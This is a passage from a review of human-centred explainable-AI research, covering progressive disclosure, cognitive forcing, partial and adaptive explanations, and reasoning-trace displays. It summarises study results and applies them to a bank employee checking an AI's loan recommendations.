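In the second study, 12 students used the program and discussed it with a researcher. Four thought the two layers contradicted each other. They saw mostly green words and expected a positive rating, without realising that one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Springer and Whittaker concluded that a system should begin with simple feedback, so people can form a rough idea of how it works, and offer the detail later, but they didn't compare such a system with the alternatives. In later experiments, they found that people were more likely to consult explanations while still working out how a system behaved.

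They suggest that one benefit of simple feedback is that it hides possible errors from beginners. That may be fine for a mood diary, but it is a problem for a bank employee whose job is to find those errors.

*Incremental XAI* (2024) proposes building the simple explanation so that the detailed one adds to it without contradicting it. For a loan, the first layer could give the points for income and debt, and the second could add the smaller items without changing those two figures.

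Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure with 32 people. They compared summary and detailed explanations of an AI system's training data, each with and without progressive disclosure. People preferred the detailed explanations and rated them higher for trust, fairness and their own understanding, even though they reported a higher cognitive load. Progressive disclosure didn't reliably reduce that load, but it made people feel they had learned more.

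There may have been little load to reduce. In a second paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that load averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale even for the detailed explanations. A study of 32 people could also be too small to detect a modest reduction.

The two papers draw rather different lessons from the same results. The first recommends detailed explanations, because participants valued completeness over brevity. The second warns that participants may have overestimated how much they understood, since they skipped parts of the detailed explanations. The warning seems more relevant to the bank, because nearly all the benefits were perceptions and nobody had to make a real decision. The researchers did ask people to name the systems' strengths and weaknesses, but they regard this as a limited test of understanding. The explanations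 also didn't cover a model's reasoning. The employee might learn from a description of the training data that it included few self-employed people, but not why the system recommended refusing the applicant in front of her.

### Who opens the detail

With progressive disclosure, the people who most need the detail may not open it. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) studied such people in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, using a tutoring program that gives students hints about an algorithm, with up to six pages on why and how it chose each hint. Earlier research on the program had found that less conscientious students learned more when they had these explanations, and that students with a low need for cognition (those who don't much enjoy demanding thinking) paid less attention to them. Bahel and colleagues recruited students who scored low on both traits,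 and so were likely to benefit from the explanations but unlikely to read them.

Sixteen of these students had to click a button to see an explanation. Only seven did, and three of those went beyond the first page. Because the group was so small, the share of similar students who would click could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%. Other students may be more curious. Bahel and colleagues report that in the earlier research, students with a high need for cognition spent a median of 27 seconds on the explanation pages.

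For another 20 students, the first page opened automatically beside the hint. If they tried to close it within 27 seconds, they saw a message explaining why it was worth reading and asking whether they were sure. Fourteen of them went on to further pages. This group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the group with the button, and learned significantly more. The design changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the automatic opening contributed. Its effect may also fade. Students looked at the first page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on.

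People don't always read the explanations they are shown. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The 283 people in their analysis made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that case missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

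Carelessness alone doesn't explain this. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because people hurried through the easy cases. Spillner and colleagues put the hidden instruction in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, and they now think they hid it too well.

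More worryingly, people spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. This is efficient if their shared choice is right. But if the employee and the system both overlook that the applicant has repaid a debt, their agreement gives the employee a reason not to open the detail that would reveal the mistake.

The effect on error detection is easy to calculate:

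share of mistakes caught = o × d + (1 − o) × s

Here o is how often the employee opens the detail when the AI is wrong, d is how often she then catches the mistake, and s is how often she catches it from the short layer alone. Suppose d is 80% and s is 30%. If she opens the detail for 60% of the mistakes, she catches 60% of them, and if she opens it for 20%, she catches 40%. A bank can't tell these cases apart by counting clicks across all files, because most files contain no mistake. It would have to plant some errors and check whether she opens the detail for those files.

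The short layer therefore needs to include whatever would make the user suspicious. For example, "£12,000 debt; applicant reports repaying it" gives them a reason to click that "High debt" doesn't.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision to make people think about it. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that AI explanations need something similar, because people rarely study each one and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. This argument is close to the cost-benefit account of checking, but the designer makes an answer harder to accept instead of easier to check.

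In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a warning when its confidence was low. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

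| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. It made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which implies that it led people to get some other questions wrong. The figures in the table suggest that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67% of the time with forcing. If these rough estimates hold, forcing would lower overall accuracy once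 the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. A bank whose AI was right more often than that might still choose forcing if wrongful refusals were serious enough.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so a button may work about as well as a 30-second wait. The button would save an employee with forty files 20 minutes of waiting. But this button hid the AI's suggestion as well as the explanation. Progressive disclosure usually shows the suggestion and hides only the explanation, which gives people less reason to think for themselves.

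Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But in comparisons between the kinds of design, forcing made the system seem significantly more complex without significantly lowering trust or people's wish to use it. Difficulty ratings were almost the same.

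The benefit also varied with people's need for cognition. With forcing, people with a high need for cognition gave the best complete answer to 11% of the questions the AI got wrong, up from 2%. For people with a low need for cognition, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient.

Making a choice first doesn't ensure that people read the explanation that follows. Everyone in the analysis by Spillner and colleagues chose first, and they still hurried through the explanations when the AI agreed with them. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that these designs also explain only the machine's own recommendation and don't help people judge the other options. A two-sided explanation would provide some of that help.

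*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes a more radical design that gives an explanation but no recommendation. For a choice between meals, the AI might note that avocados contain a lot of fat and let people draw the conclusion. The idea comes from research on navigation aids, where people processed information more actively and learned more without a suggested route. The bank's system could list the debts and missed payments without recommending refusal.

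It is also unclear whether cognitive forcing keeps working over time. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested it within single sessions. An employee who faces the same pause every day for a year may start checking her messages during it instead of thinking about the decision.

### Leaving part of the explanation out on purpose

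A partial explanation gives some of the support for an answer and leaves the reader to work out the rest. For a route across town, it might add up the distances for only the first half of the journey. The design relies on people doing the remaining work instead of taking the unfinished explanation as proof.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested a solution and gave no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

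This order counts somewhat against the theory, because a partial explanation could have beaten a full one if the gap made people think harder. The results are what one would expect if only the amount of useful information mattered, and half of it was better than none. Forcing may still have contributed, but the comparison can't show that it did. A partial explanation also saves the reader effort only if completing it is easier than reading the rest.

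Both tasks suited the design because people had everything they needed in front of them. They could add up the missing distances or reread the sentence. Fok and Weld's maze is similar, because a reader can fill a small gap in the path. A loan file differs because an employee can't work out an omitted reason from the reasons she is given. If the explanation lists only the applicant's income and debts, she can't infer that the system also used the postcode. A safer partial explanation for the bank would list every fact the system used and leave the employee to judge whether together they justify a refusal.

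### Fitting the detail to the reader or the case

An adaptive explanation changes with the user, the time available or the system's confidence. This design assumes that the system can infer what the user needs, perhaps better than the user can.

The study by Bahel and colleagues is one of the few tests with people, and it supports adapting when an explanation appears. They don't show it to everyone because more conscientious students had learned less with explanations than without them. But the new experiment included only students who scored low on both traits, so it didn't compare adapting with opening the first page for everybody. It also measured learning, not whether people caught an AI's mistakes. A bank that copied this approach would have to give its staff personality tests, which they might reasonably resent.

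Adapting the detail to a person's role is less intrusive. Bahel and colleagues describe a study of a system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred a less detailed explanation and clinicians a more detailed one. Both groups saw both versions, so a system could let them choose. These findings are again about preferences, and in other studies people have liked formats that didn't help them.

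Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose language-model explanations that adapt to the reader's background and situation. They interviewed six AI experts and six nursing staff in German home care, where staff work under time pressure and vary in their training and command of German. They then developed ten design principles and five mock-up screens, which they haven't tested on users. One of their aims is to favour explanations that are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. A hurried nurse might find such an explanation easier to use, but it could also hide the real reason for a recommendation when that reason is implausible. Meske and colleagues also raise the question of how to keep such explanations faithful.

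A system could also show more detail where it is less certain. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, suggest ranking the steps of a model's reasoning by

S(v) = U(v) × D(v)

where U measures how uncertain step v is, and D how much the later conclusions depend on it. Suppose the step that treats a £12,000 debt as unpaid has an uncertainty of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9. It scores 0.54, and the display opens it first. A step that reads the applicant's income from a payslip might matter just as much but have an uncertainty of only 0.1, so it scores 0.09 and stays closed.

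Conklin and North call this rule a design hypothesis. Its weak point is the uncertainty term, U, because a model that is confidently wrong about the payslip would give that step a low score, and the display would hide the mistake. They therefore require that users can always open a low-scoring step and that contradictions stay visible whatever their score. Uncertainty displays have a poor record so far. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading uncertain words made people accept more wrong answers.

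There seem to be no published user tests yet of explanations that get longer or shorter depending on time pressure or the system's uncertainty. Such tests should include cases where the system is confident but wrong, because an adaptive display would show the employee the least detail in those cases.

### Exploring a reasoning trace

Interactive displays apply progressive disclosure to long reasoning traces. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used one language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the traces of another, DeepSeek-R1, into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. Readers first see a one-sentence summary of each phase. They can click on a phase to see its parts, and click again to read the original text. There are two layouts, one showing the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

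Eighteen people used both layouts and the raw text, each with a different problem. The scores in the first and last rows are medians.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the model's strategy, from 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who judged the answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

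People described the model's strategy better with the displays, and their workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with the raw text. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the displays. With the displays, participants also estimated far more accurately how much of the trace the model had spent on checking, but the displays showed them that figure.

The displays didn't save a significant amount of time, perhaps because people spent time clicking around. They also didn't help people judge whether the answer was right, but there was little room to improve because the problems were easy and almost everyone succeeded with the raw text. ReTrace makes a trace less tiring to explore, but nobody knows yet whether it helps people catch a wrong answer.

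When the model's answer is right, much of the trace may be safe to collapse. For one problem, 88% of the steps were checks and reconsiderations, and a participant said that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. When the answer is wrong, the most useful line in the trace may be a doubt that the model expressed and then dismissed. A one-sentence summary such as "the model checked its answer in several ways" would give the reader no reason to look for that line.

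Conklin and North try to deal with this in their own prototype, which is meant to have four levels, from an overview of a whole conversation down to the original passages. They propose requiring each summary to show how many steps it covers and any disagreements the model left unresolved. They have no user results yet, but they plan to compare their workspace with ordinary chat and with raw reasoning, using both correct and incorrect advice. They will count separately how often users accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. ReTrace still needs a test of this kind.

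In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people either barely touched an interactive explanation or played with it at length. One participant understood how it worked but added, "I don't know what I should do." The researchers responded with a video example and reminders to use the explanation. A specific task, such as checking every debt against the credit report, would probably help the bank employee more than a general invitation to explore.

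These displays need the original trace as their bottom layer. Conklin and North note that services running open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash return the trace, but a bank that uses GPT-6.2 Astra has no trace to show there. The bank can still link to the applicant's file, where the employee can check the debts herself.
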